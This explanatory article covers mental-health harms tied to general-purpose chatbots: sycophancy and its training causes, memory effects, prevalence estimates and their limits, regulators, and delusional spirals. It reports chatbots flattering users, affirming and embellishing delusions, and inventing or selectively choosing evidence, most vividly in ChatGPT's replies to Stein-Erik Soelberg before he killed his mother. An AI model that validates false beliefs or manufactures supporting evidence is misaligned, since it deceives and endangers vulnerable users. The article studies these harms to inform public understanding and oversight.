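# Mental-health and safety harms to chatbot users, and how regulators have assessed them

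## General-purpose chatbots and the officials who oversee them

A general-purpose chatbot is a conversational AI product that people can use for any task, such as fixing a spreadsheet or talking through a divorce. The best known is OpenAI's ChatGPT, and others include Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. Users' families, doctors, journalists and public officials have linked these products to serious harm, and several kinds of regulator now examine how developers handle the risk.

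Most of the concern is about four harms. Some users have developed delusions, or had existing ones worsen, while a chatbot affirmed their beliefs. Some have hurt themselves or died by suicide after discussing self-harm or suicide with a chatbot. Others have become emotionally dependent, meaning they need the chatbot so much that its absence distresses them or it crowds out other relationships and activities. Finally, minors have had sexual, violent or otherwise unsafe exchanges with products built mainly for adults.

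ChatGPT has so many users that even a rare harm could affect many people. In early December 2026 OpenAI said ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users, up from more than 900 million in February, as Faisal reported in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (2026). The true number of people is probably somewhat lower. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*, OpenAI acknowledges in its own research that someone with several accounts or devices can be counted more than once.

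It is harder to establish how much of this use is personal. The most detailed public count comes from *How People Use ChatGPT*, a September 2025 working paper in which Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues sorted a sample of consumer messages by topic. Relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9% of messages, and health, fitness, beauty and self-care for 5.7%. Because these are shares of messages, they could reflect a few people who write often or many who write rarely. The data end in mid-2025. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) addresses the separate question of how many users show signs of a crisis.

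### How a chatbot produces a reply

Each of these products runs on a large language model, a program that calculates how likely each possible token (a word or part of a word) is to come next in a text. The software gives the model the conversation so far, along with standing instructions from the developer. It then uses the model's probabilities to pick a token, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again until the reply is complete. Unless the product also searches the web or opens a file, this process does not check what the user says against outside information. If a user writes that the neighbours are spying on them, that claim becomes part of the text the model uses to calculate its reply, whether or not it is true.

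*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) describes the three usual stages of turning a text predictor into an assistant: pre-training on huge amounts of arbitrary text, supervised fine-tuning on curated pairs of prompts and good replies, and preference alignment, which pushes the model towards replies that people prefer. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the last stage for ChatGPT. The model writes replies to a prompt, OpenAI rates them on a set of reward signals, and an update makes highly rated replies more likely. The signals cover whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

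### Why agreement can pay

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. Researchers have usually blamed preference alignment for it. People like hearing that they are right, and if raters choose the agreeable reply a little too often, training will reward agreement.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the mathematics (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common form of preference alignment). Developers first fit a reward model, which gives every reply a score, so that the gap between two scores predicts which reply raters would choose. In the idealised case, training then changes the probability of each reply as follows:

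new probability = old probability × exp(β × score) ÷ Z

Here β measures how hard training pushes towards high scores, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the model at first agrees with a user's false claim 30% of the time, and that raters prefer the agreeing reply to the correcting one in 60% of comparisons. If all agreeing replies share one score and all correcting replies another, agreement rises to 39% when β is 1 and to 59% when β is 3, even though the raters' preferences are the same in both cases. The effect nearly vanishes where the model is almost certain of its answer before this training, and it reverses where raters prefer correction. In their experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that reward gaps in favour of agreement were common.

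In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. By the company's account, the new version not only flattered users but was also "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions". Before the release, some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but the standard evaluations looked good, users in a small trial liked it, and no test measured sycophancy. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it.

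Still, most sycophancy may not begin with preference alignment. Yang and colleagues tested three small open models whose makers publish a copy from each stage of training. Preference alignment raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The benchmark closest to an emotional conversation scores whether a reply validates the user, avoids direct advice and accepts the user's framing. The models scored 41% to 53% on it after pre-training and 74% to 84% after supervised fine-tuning. Their scores barely changed in later training.

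Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that sycophancy covers two behaviours with different origins. One is deference to a claim in the prompt, which they found in every model that had only been pre-trained. Even those models gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable source. The other is capitulation, where a model drops its answer because the user objects. When the objection included no reason or alternative answer, the pre-trained models mostly kept their answers, while every model with later training gave way more often. Yang and colleagues found the reverse when they used increasingly elaborate rebuttals, so the wording of the objection seems to matter a good deal.

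Neither study tested a commercial chatbot, so OpenAI's account is the more direct evidence about ChatGPT. The dispute still matters for deciding who is responsible. Attributing the problem to preference alignment tends to blame users for preferring agreement. But developers select the fine-tuning data, as Yang and colleagues point out, and the GPT-4o episode shows that a developer also decides how much weight to give users' approval.

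### What memory and long conversations add

A chatbot's memory is text that the software has kept and adds to the model's input when it seems relevant. The model does not ordinarily learn from a user as they talk. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail as possible sources. Users can correct or delete remembered details and turn memory off, although OpenAI may still use limited context for safety in rare, high-risk situations.

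Stored context can make a model more agreeable. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 US college students use a chatbot for two weeks, then tested five models' personal advice with and without that history. When the models received a memory profile of the student, overly agreeable advice rose by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change.

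Sycophancy can arise from what a chatbot's memory notes leave out. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations in which a user voiced a mistaken belief, then passed them through three commercial memory systems. The notes tended to preserve the user's misconception and lose the assistant's correction. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched from a right answer to the user's wrong one 5.7% of the time when it had the full conversation, and 41.2% of the time when it had only the notes from one system, Mem0. On science and medical questions, the rates were 1.1% and 3.5%. Sycophancy fell sharply if the user had explicitly admitted the mistake. ChatGPT uses a different memory system, and OpenAI said in 2025 that memory worsened sycophancy in some cases but that it had no evidence of a broad increase.

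In a long conversation, a chatbot's early concession can shape its later replies, because earlier messages, including its own, stay in the input (up to a limit). *EUDAIMONIA*, a 2026 evaluation of AI behaviour, cites research in which models often adopted the user's view under sustained pressure. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) found that models in medical dialogues held less firmly to their first assessment as a user kept raising other possibilities, which makes it easier for a model to endorse a wrong self-diagnosis.

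OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken in long conversations. ChatGPT might correctly give a crisis referral, such as a hotline number, when a user first mentions suicide, yet give an unsafe answer many messages later. By May 2026, OpenAI reported in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) that safe responses had improved by 50% in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm. The company did not publish the starting rate, so the figure does not show how often the model still fails. The same update introduced short-lived "safety summaries", which carry warning signs from one chat to another.

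### Why people confide in a product not sold as therapy

Companion chatbots, such as Replika and Character.AI, are designed mainly for an ongoing personal relationship or role-play. In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI instead describes ChatGPT as a tool that helps people make progress, learn something or solve a problem "and then get back to your life". But this distinction is one of design and marketing, and a general-purpose chatbot with memory and a warm manner can still become a companion for someone who treats it as one.

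Many people use ChatGPT for personal matters. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that people had started to use it for "deeply personal advice", which the company had seen less of a year earlier, when such use was not a primary focus. Convenience must be part of the reason, since ChatGPT is already on the user's phone and answers at any hour. People may also mention a worry in the middle of an ordinary request, without having decided to seek help.

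Privacy from other people may also matter. *Anthropomorphic technology in everyday life* (Monteith, Glenn and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that some people disclose more to a computer than to a human during health screening, and that human-like language can encourage disclosure. It also cites work in which people put less effort into opening up to a chatbot when they wanted empathy. Much of this research concerns older systems, many of them customer-service bots, so it is only a rough guide to ChatGPT.

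Users also report benefits, including comfort and a place to think aloud, and some experimental evidence suggests that a chatbot can help. In 2025 Heinz, Mackin and colleagues published a randomised trial of Therabot, a generative AI chatbot built for mental-health treatment. They assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders to either Therabot or a waiting list. After four weeks, depression scores had fallen by about 6.1 points in the Therabot group and 2.6 points in the waiting-list group. A waiting list is a weak comparison because it cannot separate the treatment's effect from the effects of attention and expectation. Staff also monitored Therabot's messages, which nobody does for most conversations with a general-purpose chatbot. The trial is good evidence that the technology can help under supervision, but much weaker evidence about the effects of ChatGPT.

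### The officials

Four kinds of official have a role in overseeing these products:

- A state attorney general is a US state's chief legal officer, who enforces its consumer protection law and can sue companies that break it.
- The US Federal Trade Commission enforces federal law against unfair and deceptive business practices.
- A data-protection authority, such as Italy's Garante, enforces the rules on how companies collect and use personal information, which for a chatbot includes whatever users confide.
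- An online-safety regulator, such as Ofcom in Britain or the eSafety Commissioner in Australia, enforces duties on internet services to protect people, especially children, from illegal or harmful material.

These regulators mostly examine chatbots that people already use, and none of them approves a chatbot before release the way a medicines agency approves a drug. They therefore often have to consider what a chatbot contributed to a harm that has already happened.

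### Causes, allegations and findings

An association means only that two things occur together more often than chance would predict. If a survey finds that the heaviest chatbot users are also the loneliest, the chatbot may have made them lonely, they may have turned to it because they were lonely, or something else, such as losing a job, may have led to both.

A contributing cause makes a harm more likely or more severe, or makes it happen sooner, and it can do so alongside other causes such as illness or bereavement. Randomised trials can establish this for a group of people, but nobody can run one for a single person's death, so investigators have to reconstruct events from chat logs, medical history and testimony.

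Legal cause is a court's judgement that a defendant's conduct is connected closely enough to a harm to hold the defendant responsible. US courts commonly ask whether the harm was foreseeable, and whether the conduct was either necessary for the harm to occur or a substantial factor in it. A chatbot could therefore contribute to a death in the scientific sense without its developer being liable.

A party's claim remains an allegation unless a court or regulator makes a finding on it. The complaints US states have filed against OpenAI therefore consist of allegations, even where they quote real conversations, and so do private claims. OpenAI has reported that a court coordinated a number of mental-health cases involving ChatGPT into a single proceeding in California, which organises the litigation without deciding who is right. A judge who refuses to dismiss a complaint has usually only assumed,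 for that ruling, that its factual claims are true, and settlements often end a case without any finding.

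## How many users are affected

Nobody has a reliable count of how many people general-purpose chatbots have harmed. The figures in public debate come from surveys, clinical case reports, lawsuits and developers' analyses of their own users' conversations. They range from less than 0.1% of users to more than 70%, mostly because they measure different things.

### OpenAI's October 2025 estimates

The best-known figures come from OpenAI, which in October 2025 estimated how many ChatGPT users showed signs of serious distress in a given week. It looked for possible psychosis (losing touch with reality) or mania (an abnormally elevated, driven state), possible suicidal planning or intent, and heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Earlier that month, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, according to ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT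 about suicide weekly*. The last column of the table below applies OpenAI's percentages to that count.

| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

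Some users fall into more than one group, so the rows can't be added to get a total. Depending on the overlap, the three groups could include from 1.2 million to almost 3 million people. Other conversions use a different user count. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI risks, puts the psychosis and mania group at about 490,000, which corresponds to 700 million weekly users.

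To produce the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what each kind of distress looks like in a conversation, asked outside clinicians to review its definitions, and ran a detection system on real ChatGPT traffic. The criteria differ between columns. For suicide, the share of users counts only people whose conversations contained explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also counts messages with implicit signs or suicidal thoughts.

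OpenAI called this an initial analysis and warned that the numbers could change materially as its definitions and methods improved, and that later measurements might not be comparable. Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026) point out in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* that the estimates rest on the company's own classifiers and that nobody has independently verified them.

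OpenAI does not seem to have published a newer estimate of the same kind. Its February update, *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), gave no new figures on distress. In October 2026 the company released its first report on teenagers. They used ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day on average, and fewer than 2% used it for more than three hours continuously, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese summary of Reuters' reporting. These figures measure time spent, and an average can hide the heaviest users, who more often show signs of emotional dependence. No comparable weekly estimate for Claude or Gemini seems to be public.

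Applying the 2025 percentages to ChatGPT's current 1.2 billion weekly users would give 1.8 million people with signs of suicidal planning, but this assumes that the users OpenAI has gained since then resemble the earlier ones, and that people still talk to a much-changed product in the same way. A weekly figure also doesn't show how many people are affected over a year. The yearly number could be close to the weekly one, if the same people appear every week, or many times larger, if different people do.

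### Why distress is not a count of harm

OpenAI's figures measure what people wrote to ChatGPT, not how many people it harmed. They would be well above zero even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone's mental health, because any group of 800 million people includes many who are suicidal or psychotic, and some of them will mention it to a product they use every week.

The 1.2 million users with signs of suicidal planning probably include people ChatGPT helped, people it didn't affect and people whose condition it made worse. Some were presumably not at risk. The estimate doesn't measure the size of each group. If ChatGPT worsened the condition of 1% of these users, that would be 12,000 people in a week, but the 1% is hypothetical and there is no published figure for the actual share.

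OpenAI's test scores cannot fill the gap either. ABC7 News reported that ChatGPT fails to direct people to crisis helplines 9% of the time, but that figure comes from a set of deliberately difficult conversations, and OpenAI says that error rates on such tests do not represent ordinary use. Multiplying it by 1.2 million would therefore not give a meaningful estimate.

The estimates can also miss harm. Someone who becomes more isolated, or who stops taking medication after a long conversation about it, may never write anything that the system flags as a sign of crisis. The estimates will also not count a suicidal person who only asks ChatGPT for help with homework.

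If the figures are roughly right, hundreds of thousands of people who may be acutely unwell use this product every week. A failure in a small fraction of their conversations would still affect many people, which is a good reason to test the safeguards carefully, even without knowing how often the product causes harm.

### Why rare conditions are hard to detect

OpenAI compares its problem to screening for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

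Take 1,000,000 users, of whom 0.15%, or 1,500, are really at risk. Suppose a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else:

- It correctly flags 1,350 of the 1,500 people at risk and misses 150.
- It wrongly flags 9,985 of the other 998,500.
- Of its 11,335 flags, 1,350 are right, or about 12%.

The result looks poor because people not at risk outnumber those at risk by more than 600 to one, so a small error rate among them produces more flags than a high success rate among those at risk. For at least half of the flags to be right, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about 0.14% of the people who are not at risk.

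This matters for prevalence as well as for safeguards. Anyone who simply counted the flags would conclude that 1.1% of users were at risk, over seven times the true figure. Analysts can correct for this if they know the error rates:

true share = (flagged share − false-flag rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-flag rate)

With the numbers above, the formula recovers 0.15%, but an error of a tenth of a percentage point in the false-flag rate would raise or lower that estimate by about three-quarters. If the analysts believed the rate was 0.9% instead of 1%, they would estimate that 0.26% of users were at risk, and if they believed it was 1.1%, they would estimate about 0.04%.

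The error rates in this example are invented, and OpenAI's system may do much better. In its announcement, OpenAI did not give the system's error rates or say whether it had corrected its estimates for false positives. It did say that it had to tolerate some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases, and that small differences in measurement could significantly change the reported numbers. Without the error rates, outsiders can't tell whether 0.15% is too high or too low.

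### How the definition changes the answer

Even a perfect detector would need a definition of what to look for. *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations* (McBain, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the gap between OpenAI's figure of 0.01% of messages and a survey by the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, in which 72% of teenagers had used AI chatbots as "companions". McBain and colleagues suggest that the two figures may not measure the same thing.

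*Defining mental health use of AI* (epocrates, 2026) reports a test of two definitions on 620,699 public ChatGPT conversations. Under the narrow definition, which required an identifiable real person seeking help with a psychological problem, 0.21% of the conversations concerned mental health. Under the wide one, which required only that the topic come up, 4.90% did. The same classifier scored the same conversations both times, so the 23-fold difference came from the definition alone.

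The figure from the wide definition should be treated with some caution. When tested on 370 hand-coded conversations, the classifier found 87% of the relevant ones and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest. If it made mistakes at that rate under the wide definition across the whole collection, false flags alone could produce a result close to 4.90%. epocrates treats the gap between the definitions as more reliable than either percentage, but the size of the gap is also uncertain if many of the wide definition's flags are wrong. The collection also contains only conversations that users agreed to make public, and people may well keep their most painful ones private.

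### What surveys add

With surveys, researchers can reach people whose conversations outsiders never see and ask about several products at once. They can also ask why people turned to a chatbot and whether it seemed to help, which a company's classifier can only infer.

*AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* weighted its survey responses to resemble the country's young people. It found that 19.2%, or about 8.2 million people, had used a chatbot for mental-health advice at some point. Among those users, 42.8% did so at least monthly and 5.8% daily or almost daily. Most users (91.7%) rated the advice somewhat or very helpful, with "somewhat" the more common answer.

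Such survey answers show how common the practice is among young people, but not whether the advice was safe. A user might rate a chatbot's advice as helpful even if it affirmed a mistaken belief. Surveys also tend to miss the most serious outcomes, because they can't reach people who have died and are unlikely to reach people in hospital with acute psychosis.

Estimates of how many people use chatbots for mental health support vary widely with the sample and the question. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* found that 40% of its first-year applied psychology students had used them this way, and contrasted this with 5% in an early 2024 survey of 428 US students. It also lists figures of 24% and 35% from two US samples of about 1,800 adults each, and 49% from a sample of 499 adults with a past or present mental-health condition. One review it cites gives a range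 of 3% to 70% of AI users. Psychology students are not typical of adults in general, and "mental health support" can cover anything from exam nerves to a crisis.

Questionnaires that try to measure harm directly also have problems. Diel and colleagues cite a survey of 1,000 chatbot users in which 76% showed light to moderate dependence, while OpenAI's figure for heightened attachment was 0.15%. The survey used a questionnaire, whereas OpenAI looked for signs in conversations that someone was attached to ChatGPT at the expense of their relationships, well-being or obligations. Many dependence questionnaires adapt questions about smartphone or internet addiction, and some do not separate emotional need from relying on a chatbot for work. No one has checked these questionnaires against clinical assessments, so a high score is weak evidence that a person is ill.

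### Case reports and lawsuits

A clinical case report describes one or a few patients in detail. It can record whether symptoms began before or after heavy chatbot use, what else was happening in the person's life, and what happened when the use stopped. This detail helps clinicians notice new kinds of harm and form ideas about how they work. But clinicians publish the cases that strike them as unusual, and those cases can't be used to calculate a rate of harm because they don't show how many similar users stayed well.

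Clinicians also miss cases. In the US survey of young people, 63.3% of those who had used a chatbot for mental-health advice had told no one about it, so a doctor who doesn't ask may never find out. Asking every clinic patient helps, and *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* reports a survey that did this among people seeking psychotherapy at a German university hospital. Of the 217 who had used a chatbot for their mental health in the previous three months and reported how often, 54% had done so weekly and 14% daily. ChatGPT was by far the most common choice, and hardly anyone named a tool built for mental health. People who never seek treatment may use chatbots differently.

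The number of lawsuits is close to useless as a measure of how many users are harmed, because it depends on whether a family found the conversations, wanted to sue and had a lawyer take the case. Filings may also rise because of publicity. According to OpenAI, the plaintiffs' lawyers in the California proceeding told the court in early 2026 that they intended to file a number of new cases, but this shows only that more people were bringing claims. Lawsuits can still bring out evidence that would otherwise stay private, because complaints may quote long stretches of a user's chat history and courts can require companies to hand over documents.

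OpenAI has asked the public to reserve judgement, arguing that initial filings often leave out relevant circumstances. As the defendant, it has an interest in saying so, but the point is fair and applies equally to a company's reply.

### How strong the research is

Diel and colleagues have made the broadest attempt to map research on these harms. From 3,137 records, they included 119 articles and sorted them by subject and type of evidence. There is least evidence about the most severe possible harms.

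| Subject | Articles | Main kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| General discussion of harms | 32 | Argument and opinion |
| Use for mental-health support | 29 | 18 tests of replies to invented prompts |
| Reliance on chatbots for thinking | 15 | Correlations, interviews and three experiments |
| Emotional or social dependence | 36 | 19 one-time studies of correlations |
| Delusions and psychosis | 7 | Six conceptual papers and one test with simulated users |

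Tests with invented prompts can show that a model can give a dangerous reply, but not how often real users receive one or how it affects them, since a user may ignore bad advice. Only three of the 119 articles studied interactions between patients and chatbots. Most studies of dependence measured use and well-being at the same time, so they can't establish which came first. One exception followed 3,843 adolescents and found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression.

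Several experiments suggest that handing mental work to a chatbot makes people do worse on similar tasks later, though no one has studied the long-term effects. This harm is milder than the others but has the best evidence.

The review is a limited guide to the balance of evidence because it excluded research on benefits and did not grade the quality of the studies it included, some of which were preprints. It states that it found no randomised trials, yet it describes one with 981 participants. It was published in August 2026, but its searches ended in November 2025, so it misses most of a year's research.

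Bengio and colleagues reached a similar view in February 2026, finding no clear evidence that chatbot use causes any particular mental-health issue and noting a lack of systematic studies. They remained concerned because some research suggests that people with existing vulnerabilities use chatbots more heavily, and other work suggests that chatbots may amplify delusional thinking in people already prone to it. If both are true, the people most at risk also use chatbots the most.

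The two reviews drew on much the same early research, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it may appear. "No clear evidence" of harm does not show that chatbots are safe, because almost nobody has carried out the large long-term studies that could detect a modest increase in psychosis or suicide attempts.

### What an independent estimate would need

To estimate how many people are in distress, an outside researcher would need a random sample of users that included their private conversations, and definitions fixed in advance. According to epocrates, McBain and colleagues propose separating crises, explicit requests for clinical help and ordinary emotional talk. Clinicians would then have to check a sample of the conversations, including many that the detector did not flag, to measure its error rates. The researcher would also need a way to recognise when several accounts belong to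 one person.

To estimate harm, researchers would also need to know what happened to people afterwards, how much they had used the chatbot and which version, what condition they were in beforehand, and how similar people fared without it.

No single organisation holds all the data needed to count affected users. Developers have the conversations and account records. Hospitals, insurers and coroners record diagnoses and causes of death, but usually not chatbot use. Survey researchers can ask about both health and chatbot use, but they depend on what people remember and are willing to disclose. No public body runs a routine surveillance system that combines these records. *Generative AI as a de facto mental health provider*, a policy brief from May 2026, says that robust epidemiological data on the use of generative AI tools for mental health are not yet available.

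Some of the secrecy is justified, because these conversations are among the most sensitive records a company can hold and few users would expect a stranger to read them. But privacy also leaves developers as the main judges of how common the problem is among their customers. In 2026 Common Sense Media's *What We Still Need to Know About the New ChatGPT for Teens* listed several basic figures that were still unknown, including how many parents and teenagers had linked their accounts.

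Developers have begun to share limited data about their users. In August 2026 Transluce, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, released a privacy-preserving dataset on how people talk to ChatGPT and Claude about mental health. OpenAI and Anthropic had given it anonymised information about real use, and Transluce published a template of its legal agreements with them. It used the information mainly to make its simulated users more realistic. Simulation avoids exposing real people in crisis to risky replies, but it can't show how many people are in crisis. In Tech Policy Press' *We Need to Know More About How AI Is Affecting Mental Health*, Jared Moore, a researcher who had tested chatbots with simulated prompts, said he wanted to see how the problems appeared in "actual people's interactions with chatbots".

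Anthropic has also let outside researchers set the questions. In a 2026 pilot, groups at Stanford and Oxford and the AI evaluator METR each studied about 250,000 Claude conversations, according to Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations*. The analysis ran inside Anthropic's systems, which output only aggregate findings. This protects users' privacy and lets researchers study conversations that nobody chose to make public. But the samples are small for rare events. If one conversation in 10,000 showed signs of psychosis, each sample would contain about 25 such conversations. Aggregate findings also can't show whether those users later recovered, went into hospital or died.

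## How chatbots can reinforce delusions

A delusion is a fixed belief that a person keeps despite evidence against it. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) gives the most developed account of how a chatbot could strengthen one. The title refers to a psychiatric condition in which two people share a delusion and reinforce it in each other. The paper proposes a feedback loop in which the user's statements shape the chatbot's replies, the replies strengthen the user's belief, and the stronger belief shapes the next replies. A series of exchanges that follows this pattern is often called a delusional spiral.

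### The feedback loop

The loop starts when a user voices a belief. Someone might write that a colleague seems to be reading their email. The chatbot usually can't check this, but it may still reply that the worry makes sense. It may also suggest a motive for the colleague or list other signs to look out for. These additions are probably more dangerous than simple agreement, because they give the user new material that seems to come from an independent source.

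Dohnány and colleagues give several reasons why a user might believe such a reply. A person's confident tone is usually some indication of how much they know, but a chatbot writes fluently and confidently whether or not it is right. Users also tend to underestimate how sycophantic a chatbot is. Someone who has come to see the chatbot as a friend may find it even harder to doubt.

Treating the colleague as a spy in one reply makes the chatbot more likely to do so again. Its memory can also carry the belief into a new conversation, often without the correction, as in Bensal and colleagues' tests.

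Meanwhile, users get less correction from other people. A friend who hears the same suspicion every day will eventually object or change the subject, while the chatbot will keep discussing it. Dohnány and colleagues suggest that socially anxious people may come to prefer the chatbot because it can't reject them, which leaves them fewer chances to test their beliefs against other people's. They expect the loop to be most dangerous for people with existing mental-health conditions, such as people with psychosis, who tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence.

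To test whether the loop could occur, the team used GPT-4o-mini to play both the user and the chatbot in 300 simulated ten-turn conversations about a worrying event at work. Paranoia on either side increased paranoia on the other. This is weak evidence about people, because no human took part and in some runs the researchers had told the chatbot to reinforce paranoia. Two team members who work in UK mental-health clinics also report seeing similar dynamics in patients with emerging psychosis or mania, but they give no numbers.

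### The killing of Suzanne Adams

On August 5, 2025, police in Greenwich, Connecticut, found 83-year-old Suzanne Adams and her 56-year-old son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, dead in their home. Medical examiners ruled her death a homicide and his a suicide. Soelberg had moved in with his mother in 2018 after a divorce, and had worked in the technology industry until 2021. Police reports from late 2018 onward describe problems with alcohol, suicide threats and suicide attempts.

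In October 2024 Soelberg began posting videos that compared chatbots. He later shared many of his conversations with ChatGPT, which he called "Bobby" and considered his best friend. According to press accounts, he told ChatGPT that the new packaging on a bottle of vodka meant someone was trying to poison him, and it replied that this fitted a covert attempt to kill him. It also accepted his claim that his mother had tried to drug him through his car's air vents. When he asked it to look for hidden messages in a Chinese food receipt, it told him that symbols on the receipt related to his mother and a demon. It assured him that he was not insane and put his risk of delusion at "near zero".

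In December 2025 First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, sued OpenAI. The bank alleges in its complaint that the chatbot "eagerly accepted every seed" of Soelberg's delusions and turned them into a world of conspiracies against him. The conversations are strong evidence that ChatGPT affirmed and added to his delusions, but much weaker evidence on whether he would have killed his mother if he had never used a chatbot. His difficulties went back years, and nobody can observe how his illness would have developed without one.

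### Why repeated agreement persuades

Repeated agreement from a chatbot can quickly strengthen a person's belief. Suppose a man thinks there is a 10% chance that his neighbour is spying on him, which is odds of 1 to 9. He raises the idea with a chatbot five times. It agrees every time, and he treats each agreement as evidence that doubles the odds. By the end the odds are 32 to 9, and his confidence has risen from 10% to 78%.

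Bayes' rule gives the correct way to update:

new odds = old odds × (chance of agreement if the belief is true ÷ chance of agreement if it is false)

Doubling the odds would be right if the chatbot were twice as likely to agree with a true belief as with a false one. But if it always agrees, it is equally likely to agree with either, so its agreement is no evidence that the belief is true. The man should still be at 10%, however many times it agrees.

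His mistake is easy to describe, and it would be reassuring if only people who made it were at risk. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, examined whether a user who follows Bayes' rule perfectly could still end up deluded. In their model, the user wants to know which of two claims is true, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and starts at 50%. Each round of conversation has four steps:

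1. The user voices one of the two opinions. The more confident she is in an opinion, the more likely she is to voice it.
2. The chatbot privately looks at two pieces of evidence, each of which has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth.
3. The chatbot reports one piece. With probability π it does so sycophantically, choosing whatever will most strengthen the opinion she has just voiced and making it up if necessary. Otherwise it picks a piece at random and reports it truthfully.
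4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule.

In the basic version, the user assumes that every report is honest and chosen at random, so each one multiplies the odds of whichever claim it supports by 1.5 (60% divided by 40%). Chandra and colleagues call it a catastrophic spiral if she becomes at least 99% confident in the falsehood within 100 rounds. If she starts at even odds, reaching 99% takes 12 more reports supporting the falsehood than supporting the truth.

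They simulated 10,000 conversations at each of 11 values of π. Catastrophic spirals almost never happened with an honest chatbot. They were already significantly more common when π was 0.1, and they occurred in half of conversations when the chatbot was always sycophantic. If the user happened to voice the wrong opinion a few times early on, the chatbot supported it, which made her more likely to voice it again. This happened even though the simulated chatbot had no goal of misleading anyone. A chatbot that made things up at random, regardless of her opinion, caused fewer spirals.

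This user reasons perfectly but misunderstands the chatbot, so in one sense she makes the same mistake as the man with the neighbour. Chandra and colleagues also tested two remedies. Making the chatbot truthful reduced spirals but did not eliminate them, because it could still select facts that suited the user. Telling the user exactly how a sycophantic chatbot behaves, and letting her estimate π during the conversation, helped much more. Even so, spirals remained significantly more common than with an honest chatbot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. Above that level they declined, because a very sycophantic chatbot is easy to detect. Some excess risk remained when the remedies were combined. The truthful chatbot misled informed users more than the one that invented evidence, probably because selective reporting is harder to spot.

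The risk to the informed user is small. Someone who starts at even odds and understands the chatbot correctly would reach 99% confidence in a falsehood in at most about 1% of conversations, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she thought possible. If it happened more often, her 99% confidence would not be justified. Chandra and colleagues argue that even small rates matter because so many people use chatbots, and quote Sam Altman's remark that "0.1% of a billion users is still a million people".

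The simulated user has no friends, newspapers or doctor, and she never loses sleep or becomes manic. The model therefore can't show how real spirals arise, but it shows that they can happen without illness or bad reasoning. It also suggests that warning people about sycophancy will help but won't solve the problem. Chandra and colleagues note that Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, two users whose cases received wide press coverage, continued to spiral even after they came to suspect that their chatbots were sycophantic.

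### What the chat logs contain

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied the chat logs of 19 users whom a chatbot had harmed psychologically, according to the users or their families. The logs contained 391,562 messages, and most of the conversations were with GPT-4o. Some participants had answered a public call for volunteers. Others came through journalists or the Human Line Project, a support group for people who believe that AI has harmed them.

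The researchers read samples of the logs and wrote 28 codes for what a message might contain, such as a chatbot's claim to be sentient. They then had an AI model, Gemini 3 Flash, apply the codes to every message. To check its work, they labelled 560 items themselves. The model matched the human majority label 77.9% of the time. Its kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.57, close to the 0.61 among the human raters. Agreement was far lower on a few codes, including whether a chatbot had misrepresented its abilities, for which the model's kappa was only 0.08.

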